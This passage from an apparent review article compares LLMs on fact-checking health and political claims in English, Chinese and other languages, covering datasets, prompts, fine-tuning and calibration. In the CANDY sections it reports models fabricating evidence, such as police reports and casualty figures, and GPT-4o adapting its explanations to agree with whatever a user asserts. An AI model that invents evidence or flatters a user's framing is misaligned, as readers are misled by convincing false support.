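This difficulty hardly affects CANDY, where politics had the second-highest accuracy. Its claims have only two labels, the researchers removed subjective rumours, and the verdicts come largely from official sources. Political claims in the dataset are often labelled false because a government body has denied them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models would handle disputed statements in an election campaign.

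### Faulty explanations in CANDY

The explanations that models gave for their verdicts show some of these causes at work. Guo and colleagues had eleven models explain their verdicts on 2,000 claims each. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with the evidence and found flaws in 4,891, which they sorted into seven types:

| Type of flaw | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 1,703 | Citing media reports that confirm a motorway accident which never happened |
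| Factual inconsistency | 1,340 | Agreeing that volcanic activity on the Moon ended 3 billion years ago, when it lasted until about 2 billion years ago |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 716 | Accepting a story about the arrest of human traffickers because the police often make such arrests |
| Too little information | 451 | Rejecting a claim that mahjong helps prevent dementia because the World Health Organization hasn't announced it |
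| Context inconsistency | 362 | Rejecting antibiotics for COVID-19 patients with a bacterial infection because antibiotics don't work against viruses |
| Logical inconsistency | 314 | Counting the years from 2003 to 2023 as 15 |
| Instruction inconsistency | 5 | Replying with an unrelated news item |

In a sample of 100 breaking-news claims, about 30% of the replies contained stock phrases similar to the invented police report about the Jilin killings, such as statements that official institutions had emphasised the incident and major broadcasters had covered it. Invented or incorrect facts were most common for claims about society and disasters, where models also made up details such as casualty figures. Such details are particularly dangerous for readers because a false story with a police report attached is more convincing than the original rumour.

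The models' answers also rarely mentioned that their information might be out of date. On average, they included the model's knowledge cut-off in less than 30% of cases, though Yi-large's did so in more than 95%.

Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 4,463 (91.2%) came with a wrong verdict. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe this figure as the share of wrong verdicts that had a flawed explanation. The flaws may have contributed to the wrong verdicts, as they believe, but the counts can't show which came first, because a model can hardly justify a wrong verdict without giving a flawed explanation. The other 428 flawed explanations came with a right verdict, so accuracy can't detect them.

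### English health claims by topic and source

Health covers very different kinds of claims. Garg and Fetzer's test in 21 languages contained only true claims, but they also ran an English experiment on 9,088 true and false claims from PUBHEALTH, a dataset of mostly American health claims that journalists had checked. The researchers assigned topics by searching for keywords in the information attached to each claim.

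In a version of the study with six models, overall error rates ranged from 27.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 44.1% for Phi-4. By topic, error rates were lowest on COVID-19 and highest on general health; by source, they were lowest on Fox News and highest on the website of the journal *Nature*. The highest error rate on COVID-19 was 47.3%, above every model's overall rate, so at least one model did worse on that topic than on the full set. The paper's statement that all the models did best on COVID-19 therefore can't be quite right.

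A logistic regression that considers topic and source together gives a different picture:

| Type of claim | Odds ratio for a correct verdict | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 instead of abortion | 1.58 | Yes |
| Politics instead of abortion | 1.30 | No |
| General health instead of abortion | 0.93 | No |
| *Nature* instead of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 8.55 | Yes |
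| Fox News instead of the CDC | 1.62 | No |
| A source outside the five named ones instead of the CDC | 0.55 | Yes |

The advantage for COVID-19 remains in the regression, and claims from the CDC, a government agency, were easier than those from the large group of other sources. But *Nature* goes from the hardest source to by far the easiest. Its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 49, which suggests that very few claims came from *Nature*, so neither result for it is reliable. The regression also doesn't adjust for whether a claim is true, so unequal shares of false claims could explain part of the differences.

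Garg and Fetzer suggest that models do worse on PUBHEALTH than on officially authorised health claims because its claims come from many kinds of sources and often concern advice that depends on time or context. They didn't test these causes separately, so this is a conjecture. A plausible reason for the good results on COVID-19 is that the dataset's claims about the virus date from the first months of the pandemic in 2020, and fact-checkers around the world had published on many of the same stories long before these models were trained.

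### Tests from 2026 with health and politics in one design

COVID-19 was one of the harder topics in a more recent test. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, used language models to write 6,798 fake news articles on eight topics, one covering politics and policy and another covering COVID-19 and public health. They started from claims checked by the American website Snopes and used several strategies, such as inventing a story entirely, changing a detail in a true one, or pairing a true claim with the wrong context. Each strategy had the same mix of topics, so a larger share of subtle fakes in one topic can't explain a difference between health and politics.

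GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash (both 2025) were significantly less accurate on COVID-19 and public health, and Gemini was also weak on politics. Knowledge of well-known hoaxes about the virus probably helps little when a mostly accurate article contains one altered fact. But all the articles are fake, so a model that labels political news fake more readily than health news would score higher on politics even if it were no better at telling fake articles from real ones.

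Equal numbers of true and false items avoid this problem. They are especially useful in Chinese, because the label shares vary so much between datasets. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026) lists the totals for two collections of posts from Weibo, which give these shares of false items alongside those in CANDY:

| Domain | CANDY | Weibo | Weibo21 |
|---|---|---|---|
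| Health | 58% | 74% | 52% |
| Politics | 39% | 59% | 64% |
| Society | 46% | 62% | 55% |

With shares this different, the domains' ranking by raw accuracy could change from one dataset to another even with the same model.

*MANTIS* (2026) mainly tests whether rewriting a story in another style misleads detectors, but its topics can also be compared because it uses a subset of Weibo21 with 75 true and 75 false items for each of nine topics. The topics differed significantly, with military news easier to judge and education and disasters harder. Disasters also had the lowest accuracy in CANDY, where the labels in that domain are almost evenly split, so both datasets suggest that disaster news is hard to judge for reasons other than the balance of true and false items. 150 items per topic are too few to measure the smaller gaps between health, politics and society reliably. An accuracy of 75%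 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, as large as society's whole deficit in CANDY.

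## Models trained on different languages, tested on English and Chinese

If language gaps come from a shortage of training text, a model that has seen more Chinese should be better at judging Chinese claims. This is difficult to test because developers rarely publish how much of their training text is in each language. Only a few studies change the training itself. Most compare models from Chinese companies with models from American and European ones and assume that the Chinese models have seen more Chinese text. That assumption is probably right, but the models also differ in size, age and fine-tuning, which could also explain a higher score in Chinese.

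### Five small models on English and Chinese news

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, compared five LLMs on eight datasets. GLM (ChatGLM3-6B) and Qwen (Qwen1.5-7B) come from Chinese developers. Mistral-7B comes from a French company, and Vicuna-7B is a version of Meta's Llama 2. All four are open models, unlike the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The paper first appeared in 2023, but its revised version uses the January 2024 release of GPT-3.5.)

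Three of the datasets contain only news text. LTCR has 2,287 Chinese items from the COVID-19 pandemic, 73% of them true. FakeNewsNet and FND23 are in English. The table gives macro-F1 with the simplest prompt, an instruction to answer 1 if the news is true and 0 if it is false. The last row gives results for a small classifier fitted to each dataset using BERT's representation of the text.

| Model | LTCR (Chinese) | FakeNewsNet (English) | FND23 (English) |
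|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.8% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| GLM | 79.6% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna | 49.7% | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Mistral | 48.6% | 60.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained classifier | 94.0% | 71.3% | 55.8% |

On LTCR, the Chinese dataset, Qwen and GLM average 34 points more than Mistral and Vicuna. They lead by only 3 points on FakeNewsNet and trail by half a point on FND23. Comparing these gaps controls for the difficulty of each dataset and the general ability of each model, so this is good evidence that Qwen and GLM had an advantage specific to LTCR. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two models did better because they were optimised for Chinese, but did not test this.

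Mistral's low score may have causes other than poor Chinese. When the prompt also listed common causes of fake news, Mistral's macro-F1 on LTCR rose to 76.05%, close to GLM's 76.13% with the same prompt. Mistral could evidently read the texts well enough to judge many of them. Although its developer is American, GPT-3.5 came close to GLM with the plain prompt.

The trained classifier made about half as many errors on LTCR as Qwen (4.4% against 9.2%), but it had learned from other items in the same dataset, where true and false texts may differ in format or style. Such a difference is likely, because the classifier labelled every LTCR test item correctly when the researchers replaced BERT's representations with those of a Qwen model built to produce them. A perfect score on real news suggests that something in the texts reveals the label, or that the training and test items overlap.

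In English, the study overstates how close LLMs come to trained detectors. It describes Vicuna's 89.05% accuracy on FND23, with chain-of-thought prompting, as nearly the best result. If a model gives every item the same label and is right on a share p of them, then

$$\text{Macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{0.8905}{1.8905} \approx 47.1\%$$

This is exactly Vicuna's published macro-F1, so Vicuna recognised none of the items in the rarer class. Mistral's best accuracy on FakeNewsNet, 83.6%, has a similar weakness. It slightly exceeds that of both trained detectors, but Mistral's macro-F1 was 50%, compared with 71% and 75% for theirs.

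### Weibo posts with and without comments

The other five datasets contain social media posts and their replies. Two are from Weibo: CED, with 3,387 posts, and a set of 411 posts about COVID-19. The table gives accuracy with the plain prompts. Bi-GCN is a trained detector that also uses the structure of the replies.

| Model | CED, post only | CED, with comments | COVID-19, post only | COVID-19, with comments |
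|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 48.1% | 80.1% | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| GLM | 57.2% | 70.8% | 60.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.3% | 65.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| Mistral | 62.1% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna | 53.9% | 56.2% | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| Always the commoner label | 54.6% | 54.6% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Bi-GCN | | 93.5% | | 91.6% |

Mistral did best on CED when the models saw only the post. Qwen's macro-F1 was 37%, which implies that it called nearly every post true and caught roughly one false post in twenty. When the models also saw comments, Qwen and GLM outscored the other three by an average of 13 points. On the equivalent English test, with Twitter posts and comments, they were about 2 points behind. Their advantage on CED may come from understanding the colloquial Chinese that fills Weibo comments, which a model needs to do to notice that readers doubt the post. Input length may also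 have contributed. A CED post with its comments averages 3,456 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and Vicuna accepts at most 4,096, so the researchers had to cut some inputs short.

The COVID-19 results are much less reliable. Several scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 83, so the test set apparently had only 83 posts. At that size, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Mistral's 50.8% equals 31 out of 61, which suggests that the researchers left out posts for which it gave no usable answer. No LLM was more accurate than always choosing the more common label when given only the post, and only Qwen and GLM were when also given comments, by about 4 points.

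The English post datasets have a labelling problem. PHEME, a set of tweets about breaking news, separates rumours from other tweets, and some of its rumours later proved true. Chen and colleagues count all 1,972 rumours as false news but ask the models whether each claim is true, so a model that correctly recognises a true rumour is marked wrong. Low scores on PHEME are therefore weak evidence of how well the models judge English claims.

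### Chinese and Western models in CANDY

CANDY includes larger models and far more Chinese claims. On claims from after each model's cut-off, Guo and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over their prompts:

| Model | Training cut-off | Accuracy after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2023 | 76.2% |
| ChatGLM4 | October 2022 | 76.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | October 2023 | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 74.8% |
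| Gemini-1.5-Pro | November 2023 | 74.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | May 2023 | 74.1% |
| Llama 70B | December 2023 | 73.7% |
| Yi-large | June 2023 | 73.0% |
| Baichuan4-Turbo | April 2024 | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | October 2021 | 67.6% |

The five Chinese models in this table average 73.6% and the five American ones 73.3%, so a developer's country is a poor predictor of how well its large models judge Chinese claims. Baichuan4-Turbo, a Chinese model with a recent cut-off, was among the weakest.

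The models' cut-offs differ, so ChatGLM4's test claims cover two years and Baichuan4-Turbo's only about six months. This makes the exact ranking unreliable. The comparison is fairer for the four models with cut-offs between October and December 2023, because their test sets are nearly the same. Among these, Qwen-2.5-72B was 1.7 points ahead of Llama 70B, 0.6 ahead of Gemini-1.5-Pro and 0.8 behind GPT-4o.

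Among small models, the Chinese ones seem to have a larger lead. GLM4-9B scored 67.2%, Qwen-2.5-7B 62.8% and a 7B Llama model 58.3%. But Qwen's lead over Llama probably doesn't reflect better fact-checking, because Qwen labeled nearly everything true and had a lower F1 (27.3% compared with 30.5%). GLM4-9B's lead is more convincing because its F1 was 48.6%, though it is also a somewhat larger model.

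### The English–Chinese gap by developer

The matched claims that Ahmad and colleagues used to test RoSh, their repair for language gaps, show a clearer pattern. These are the AUROC values without the repair for the five largest models:

| Model | English | Chinese | English minus Chinese | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.020 | 0.86 (without Arabic) |
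| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.023 | 0.88 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.820 | 0.059 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.824 | 0.064 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.070 | 0.84 |

The two models from Chinese developers have gaps about a third as wide as those of the other three. With roughly 375 true and 375 false claims in the test, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013, so the gaps of 0.02 could be due to chance, but those of 0.06 and 0.07 probably aren't. The three small models have wider gaps, at 0.085 to 0.175, but none is from a Chinese developer, so the study can't show whether Chinese developers' models also have narrower gaps at that size.

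More Chinese training text is a natural explanation for the difference between developers. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the middle layers of Llama-2 favour English equivalents of the words it is about to produce. A model that works partly through English might lose accuracy on Chinese claims, and more Chinese training text might reduce the loss. This is a conjecture, and Qwen-32B's scores don't fit it well. Even that model scored lower in Chinese than on average in Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. If its training text is especially rich in Chinese, one would expect the opposite. The Chinese versions of these claims may be harder to judge, for instance because of awkward translations. That would affect all the models, so it wouldn't explain the difference between developers.

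CANDY and the matched test can both be right. CANDY measures how well each model does in Chinese, while the gap in the matched test measures how much a model's score drops from English to Chinese. For example, a model that drops 9 points from 85% in English and one that drops 2 points from 78% both score 76% in Chinese. GPT-4o may have led CANDY because it is a stronger model overall, even though it loses more in Chinese than Qwen does. CANDY has no English version, so it can't be used to check this explanation.

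The results of the two tests also agree more than their different measures suggest. Qwen and DeepSeek had the highest AUROC in Chinese as well as the narrowest gaps, and Qwen was also ahead of Llama in CANDY. GPT-4o's first place in CANDY is the main result without a counterpart, because Ahmad and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal activations, which OpenAI does not provide.

The earlier vaccine and comprehension tests give mixed evidence on whether models from Chinese developers do better in Chinese. In that language, DeepSeek-V3 was ahead of GPT-4o on the vaccine questions but well behind it on the comprehension sentences. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026), which tests models on financial misinformation, found that Llama and Mistral models did worse in Greek and Bengali than in English and Chinese. The larger Qwen3 models and the GPT models performed about equally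 well in all four languages. There is so much Chinese text online that even Western models have probably seen a lot of it, which would limit a Chinese developer's advantage.

### GPT-4 and Chinese chatbots on health rumours

Two studies compare GPT-4 directly with Chinese chatbots on health claims. In *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Generated Large Language Models*, Luo, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 in Chinese in December 2023, using 20 rumours or misconceptions and 10 true statements from a Chinese debunking platform. Both models recognised all 20 rumours. ERNIE Bot also recognised all 10 true statements, while GPT-4 recognised 7.

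With so few items, this difference could easily be chance. The two models disagreed on only three statements, and although all three favoured ERNIE Bot, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25. The perfect score on rumours is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. How GPT-4 failed is more informative. One of the true statements was that people who drink milk regularly can still lack vitamin D. GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge, explaining that milk alone might not provide enough, but still called the statement a rumour.

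ERNIE Bot seemed better informed about Chinese health advice. It recommended drinking 1,500 to 1,700 ml of water a day in mild weather and correctly attributed this to the Chinese Dietary Guidelines, while GPT-4 recommended 2 to 3 litres without naming a source. Such differences could affect verdicts on claims about national guidelines, even if they rarely matter for general medical facts.

The second study is about 90 times as large. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*, tested four models on 2,708 claims from Tencent's fact-checking platform, 2,028 of them false. The prompt was in the form of a simple request with one solved example. The published accuracies are 87.27% for GPT-4, 87.25% for ERNIE Bot, 87.00% for iFLYTEK Spark, another Chinese model, and 81.82% for GPT-3.5. (The accuracies don't quite match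 the published counts of correct answers, which give GPT-4 87.6% and ERNIE Bot 87.2%.)

With a sample this large, the true difference between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot is unlikely to exceed about two points. GPT-3.5's five-point deficit is too large to be chance. A program that always answered "false" would be right on 74.9% of the claims, so the scores are less impressive than they look. Tan and colleagues did not separate claims by date, so Tencent's verdicts may have been in any of the models' training data. If the Chinese models' training data included more of them, the test would overstate those models' ability relative to GPT-4's.

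All four models were wrong on the same 66 claims. If their errors were unrelated, one would expect only about one such claim:

$$2708 \times 0.124 \times 0.128 \times 0.180 \times 0.131 \approx 1$$

The four error rates are for GPT-4, ERNIE Bot, GPT-3.5 and Spark, and count unclear answers as errors. The models come from three developers in two countries, so their shared errors probably depend more on the claims than on how much Chinese text each model was trained on. One claim is that water left over from washing rice can be used for beauty care. All four models labeled it true, but the fact-checkers rated it false. The belief is popular and vague enough that reasonable people could disagree about the label.

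Tan and colleagues conclude that ERNIE Bot may have more potential in Chinese contexts because its explanations were closest to those of the experts, but its lead over GPT-4 was negligible (average similarity of 0.7656 versus 0.7622). When the researchers asked the models to rate the quality of the evidence behind 52 items, GPT-4 agreed best with human raters (kappa of 0.58), followed by ERNIE Bot (0.52), GPT-3.5 (0.42) and Spark, the other Chinese model (0.31).

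### Fine-tuning on fact-checked claims

A better way to study the effect of training is to vary the training data of a single model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each of their datasets. On LTCR, fine-tuning on about 1,600 labelled Chinese items raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 89.1%, close to the 90.8% that Qwen reached without any fine-tuning. On CED, using the post alone, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning worked less well on the small COVID-19 set from Weibo, where accuracy reached only 66.2%, two points above what always choosing the more common label would score.

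A modest number of labelled examples can therefore make up for most of a model's disadvantage on a Chinese dataset. But the training and test items come from the same source, so the model may learn patterns specific to that source, such as the style of official news, without getting better at assessing Chinese claims in general.

Results on X-Fact, the dataset that supplied FactSpan's older claims, suggest that this is a serious concern. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) reports that X-Fact's creators tested a model based on multilingual BERT. Its F1 was 41.9% on new claims from the sources and languages it had trained on, but fell about as far on claims in the same languages from other sources (16.2%) as on claims in new languages (16.7%).

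Shcharbakova and colleagues tested three LLMs from 2024 on X-Fact: Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Mistral Nemo (12B). The models received each claim with evidence and chose one of seven verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, an efficient method that trains only a small set of added weights. The training claims covered 13 languages, and the tests covered these and 12 others. Neither English nor Chinese was among the 25.

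Fine-tuning generally worked better than few-shot prompting, but scores remained low. The best macro-F1 in the training languages was about 0.31, for Polish and Indonesian with Qwen. Norwegian, which was not in the training set, reached 0.34. Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi, also not in the training set, stayed below 0.13 with every model, as did Arabic and Georgian, which were in it. Guessing evenly among seven equally common verdicts would give about 0.14. Training on claims in a language was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a relatively high score in that language.

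Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that a developer's official support for a language predicts success better than the amount of text available, but their results include several counterexamples. Qwen did poorly on Arabic and Bengali, which it officially supports. Norwegian had the best score, although none of the three developers lists it as supported. The researchers attribute that score to Norwegian's similarity to German and Dutch, which is plausible but untested. The mix of verdicts also differs between languages, which affects macro-F1 when there are seven classes.

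Qwen was the best model in most of the languages, including European ones. Extra Chinese training text can hardly explain its lead in Polish, so part of its advantage on Chinese claims may also come from being a better model than others of its size.

Some of the apparent language gap came from the form of the answers. The models had to give their verdicts in English, but Mistral Nemo failed to produce a valid English label for 20% of the claims, usually because it replied in the language of the claim. A correct verdict in Arabic, for example, counted as an error. Llama 3.1 failed on about 6% of the claims and Qwen on fewer than 0.5%. Among the languages from the training set, Mistral's failures were most common in Arabic, Georgian and Tamil. Asking for verdicts in the claim's language, or translating the replies before scoring them, would show how much of Mistral's deficit remains.

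Two other studies support training on Chinese fact-checks. Shcharbakova and colleagues report that Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024) found that models trained on Chinese data outperformed both multilingual models and systems that first translated Chinese claims into English, by more than 10%. Translation was particularly unreliable for idioms. *MFMDQwen* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on misinformation in several languages, with a focus on finance. It had the best score on six of nine datasets, and its most consistent gains over other models were on two Chinese ones. Its lead over strong LLMs was smaller on English datasets. This may be because general models had more to learn about Chinese misinformation, or just because the labels in the Chinese datasets follow conventions that a model can learn only from examples.

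### Bangla health claims without any extra training

Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, offer training data as an explanation for differences between small models in Bangla. They took transcripts of 286 online videos, mostly about mental health, and had them translated from English by software, with corrections by two native speakers. The models had to extract health claims from each transcript and identify the false ones. The researchers used only prompts and did no fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores for all claims pooled together:

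| Model | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| Phi-4 | 42.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 23.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 14.9% |

Farid and colleagues attribute the better results of Phi-4 and Qwen in Bangla to stronger multilingual training. That might explain why Qwen's score barely fell in Bangla while Llama's fell by a third. But it can't explain why Phi-4 scored 21 points higher in Bangla than in English, because no general model has seen more Bangla than English. A likelier cause is that experts made the reference labels by annotating the Bangla text, so the labels may fit claims extracted from the translation better than those from the English original. When F1 was averaged across videos, Phi-4 scored only 12.0% in English and 15.5% in Bangla, so the large gap in its pooled scores must come from a limited number of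 videos.

### Earlier transfer between Twitter and Weibo

Before LLMs, researchers studied whether a detector trained on rumours in one language could find them in another. Tian and colleagues trained multilingual models on labelled English tweets and tested them on Weibo without any Chinese labels. Multilingual BERT reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 93.9% when it was trained on labelled Weibo posts. XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model, reached 64.7% without Chinese labels and 94.8% with them. Since rumours and non-rumours are almost equally common in the Weibo data, 64% is a small improvement over guessing.

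They then improved the transfer through self-training:

1. The English-trained model labels Weibo posts that have no labels.
2. The researchers keep only the labels with a high predicted probability (a threshold of around 95%), in equal numbers for rumours and non-rumours.
3. A second model trains on these posts and replaces the first, and the process repeats.

The best version reached 81.3% on Weibo, so training on unlabelled Chinese posts closed more than half the gap with a model trained on Chinese labels. Transfer also worked in the other direction, with a detector trained on Weibo reaching up to 85.7% on Twitter after self-training, compared with about 96% for one trained on labelled tweets.

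Adapting a model to Chinese could greatly reduce its accuracy in English. After self-training on Weibo posts, multilingual BERT's accuracy on English tweets fell from 95.8% to 61.3%. Keeping the labelled English tweets in the training data raised English accuracy to 96.6%, and Chinese accuracy was still 78.3%. If the same happens with LLMs, a narrower gap between English and Chinese could come from a loss in English instead of a gain in Chinese, so a comparison before and after training needs both scores.

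Lin, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts for Low-Resource Domains via Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, used general English tweets and a few labelled Weibo posts about COVID-19 to find COVID-19 rumours on Weibo, so both the language and the topic changed. Their method trains the model to give similar representations to rumours in both languages, and different ones to rumours and non-rumours. Accuracy was 56.9% with the few Weibo posts alone, 69.3% when an ordinary detector trained on the tweets first, and 87.3% with the new method. In the opposite direction, from Weibo to COVID-19 tweets, the method raised accuracy from 61.6% with the few tweets alone to 76.5%.

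These detectors take replies as well as posts as input, so the patterns that transferred between Twitter and Weibo were probably in how people react to a doubtful story. The successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that factual knowledge transfers as easily between English and Chinese.

Topic can also matter more than language in transfer. Farid and colleagues describe a study of detectors in English, Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and Polish, in which transfer worked well between Arabic and Chinese because both datasets were about COVID-19. It worked poorly between English and Polish, which are more closely related, because the claims covered different topics. A detector for Chinese health rumours might therefore gain more from English health claims than from Chinese political claims, though testing this directly would require varying language and topic separately.

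## Experiments on prompts

Changing a prompt is easier than retraining a model, which takes data and money. The studies in this section mostly give the same model the same claims and vary the instructions, so the difficulty of the claims can't explain a difference in scores. However, several studies change more than one thing at a time, which makes it hard to tell what caused the difference.

### Four ways to ask about the same claim

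Qazi and colleagues put each of their 5,000 claims to eight models in four ways. Three are questions that an ordinary user might type after a claim: "Is this true?", "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?" The fourth is a page of instructions that cast the model as a professional fact-checker. They list ten checks, such as comparing figures with official statistics, and require a verdict of True, False or Other with an explanation. The published counts of definite verdicts give these certainty rates:

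| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" | Fact-checker's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 67% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B (2023) | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
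| GPT-4 (2023) | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |

Naming both options in the prompt made five of the eight models clearly more decisive than asking "Is this true?" did. Decisiveness rose by about 20 points for Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 but hardly changed for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Accuracy on definite verdicts also rose moderately for most models.

The fact-checker's instructions gave every model its highest accuracy on definite verdicts. These instructions allow an answer of True or False only "when absolutely certain", but the small models abstained much less often with them. Mistral-7B gave a verdict on 98% of claims, more than twice as many as with "Is this true?" Qazi and colleagues report that abstention-friendly accuracy fell for the smaller models, so these models gave more wrong verdicts in total even though a larger share of their verdicts was right.

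The choice of prompt had little effect on the certainty of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 gave a verdict on 61% of claims when asked "Is this true or false?" and on only 37% when given the fact-checker's instructions. The paper nevertheless describes the effect on the certainty of the GPT models as minimal.

Some of the small models' extra certainty may come from the answer format. With the three plain questions, a reply of "likely true" counted as an abstention. The fourth prompt requires the model to fill a field with one of three words, so a model that leans towards "true" may write "True". The fourth prompt was also in English for every claim, while the plain questions were in the claim's language. Role, checklist, format and language changed together, so the study can't show which of them raised accuracy. Qazi and colleagues credit the structured guidelines, which is plausible but untested.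 Asking "Is this true?" and allowing only the three words as answers would isolate the effect of the format.

They also suggest that earlier studies with elaborate prompts overestimated how well models serve the public. Their results support this for accuracy on definite verdicts, since people rarely write such prompts to check a rumour.

### Statements, denials and questions

CANDY's prompts present each claim as a statement. Guo and colleagues tested whether this encourages GPT-4o to invent evidence. They took 200 claims for which it had already invented evidence and had each one rewritten as a denial and as a question. For example, "The vaccine caused the illness" would become "The vaccine did not cause the illness" and "Did the vaccine cause the illness?"

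When the claims were phrased as denials, 93% of the responses still contained invented evidence, and 57% of the explanations had changed to support the denial. When the claims were phrased as questions, the share with invented evidence fell to 14%. In one example, the model accepted the statement that genetically modified food causes cancer and attributed this to the World Health Organization, but it also accepted the opposite statement. It explained that such foods undergo safety tests and called the claim a rumour only when the claim was phrased as a question.

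Guo and colleagues explain the fall to 14% by the model's tendency to go along with whatever the user asserts, which is a more likely explanation than chance. Because the researchers picked claims on which GPT-4o had failed, and its answers vary from run to run, running it again should bring some improvement. But the denials were selected in the same way and barely improved, so chance can't explain the fall.

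The test measures invented evidence, but the researchers do not report how many verdicts became correct. It also leaves out claims that GPT-4o had originally handled well, where a question might make no difference or even do harm. Still, it suggests that the prompt caused some of the fabrication found in CANDY, and that users should ask whether something happened instead of pasting in a claim that it did.

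### Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting in CANDY

Guo and colleagues compared four prompts: one that asks only for a verdict, one with chain-of-thought, one with solved examples, and the combination that Baichuan4-Turbo received for the Jilin story. The table gives averages for the 16 models that received all four, on claims from after each model's cut-off. (The paper's own averages for the chain-of-thought prompts include three reasoning models that it didn't test without reasoning, so they are not comparable with the others.)

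| Prompt | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68.1% | 58.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 70.5% | 60.3% |
| Few-shot | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| Both | 71.7% | 62.8% |

The more elaborate prompts improved accuracy modestly. Chain-of-thought raised it by 2.4 points on average, adding solved examples by 1.3, and using both by 3.6. GPT-4o scored 74.3% with the simplest prompt, more than most of the other models did with the most elaborate one.

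Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by five points for GLM4-9B and Yi-1.5-9B (both 2024), but lowered it slightly for Gemini-1.5-Pro, Qwen-2.5-14B and the 7B Llama model. Solved examples alone lowered accuracy for four models, three of them among the smallest. When the prompt combined both methods, only Yi-1.5-6B did worse than with the simplest prompt, by 0.8 points.

Models built to reason before answering did not have an advantage here. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) scored 73.4% with the chain-of-thought prompt, three points less than DeepSeek-V3 (2024), an ordinary model from the same company. Both were tested on the same claims because both have a cut-off of July 2024. More reasoning can't supply facts a model lacks, such as the contents of a police report, and in this format the reasoning consists of factual statements, which the model may then invent.

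### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

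$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\big|$$

Suppose a model judges 100 claims. It is 90% confident on 60 of them but right only 75% of the time. It is 60% confident on the other 40 and right 60% of the time. The first group is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. An underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one because ECE ignores the direction of the error.

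In CANDY, the average ECE over the 16 models rose from 13.3 points to 17.0 with chain-of-thought and to 15.8 with solved examples. Chain-of-thought made calibration worse in 12 models, and the damage was greatest in small ones:

| Model | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | ECE, verdict only | ECE, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 63.2% | 68.3% | 11.8 | 24.3 |
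| Yi-1.5-9B | 62.0% | 67.2% | 16.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.3% | 64.2% | 11.4 | 18.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 60.5% | 63.2% | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Llama 7B | 58.6% | 57.2% | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 76.8% | 7.2 | 5.3 |

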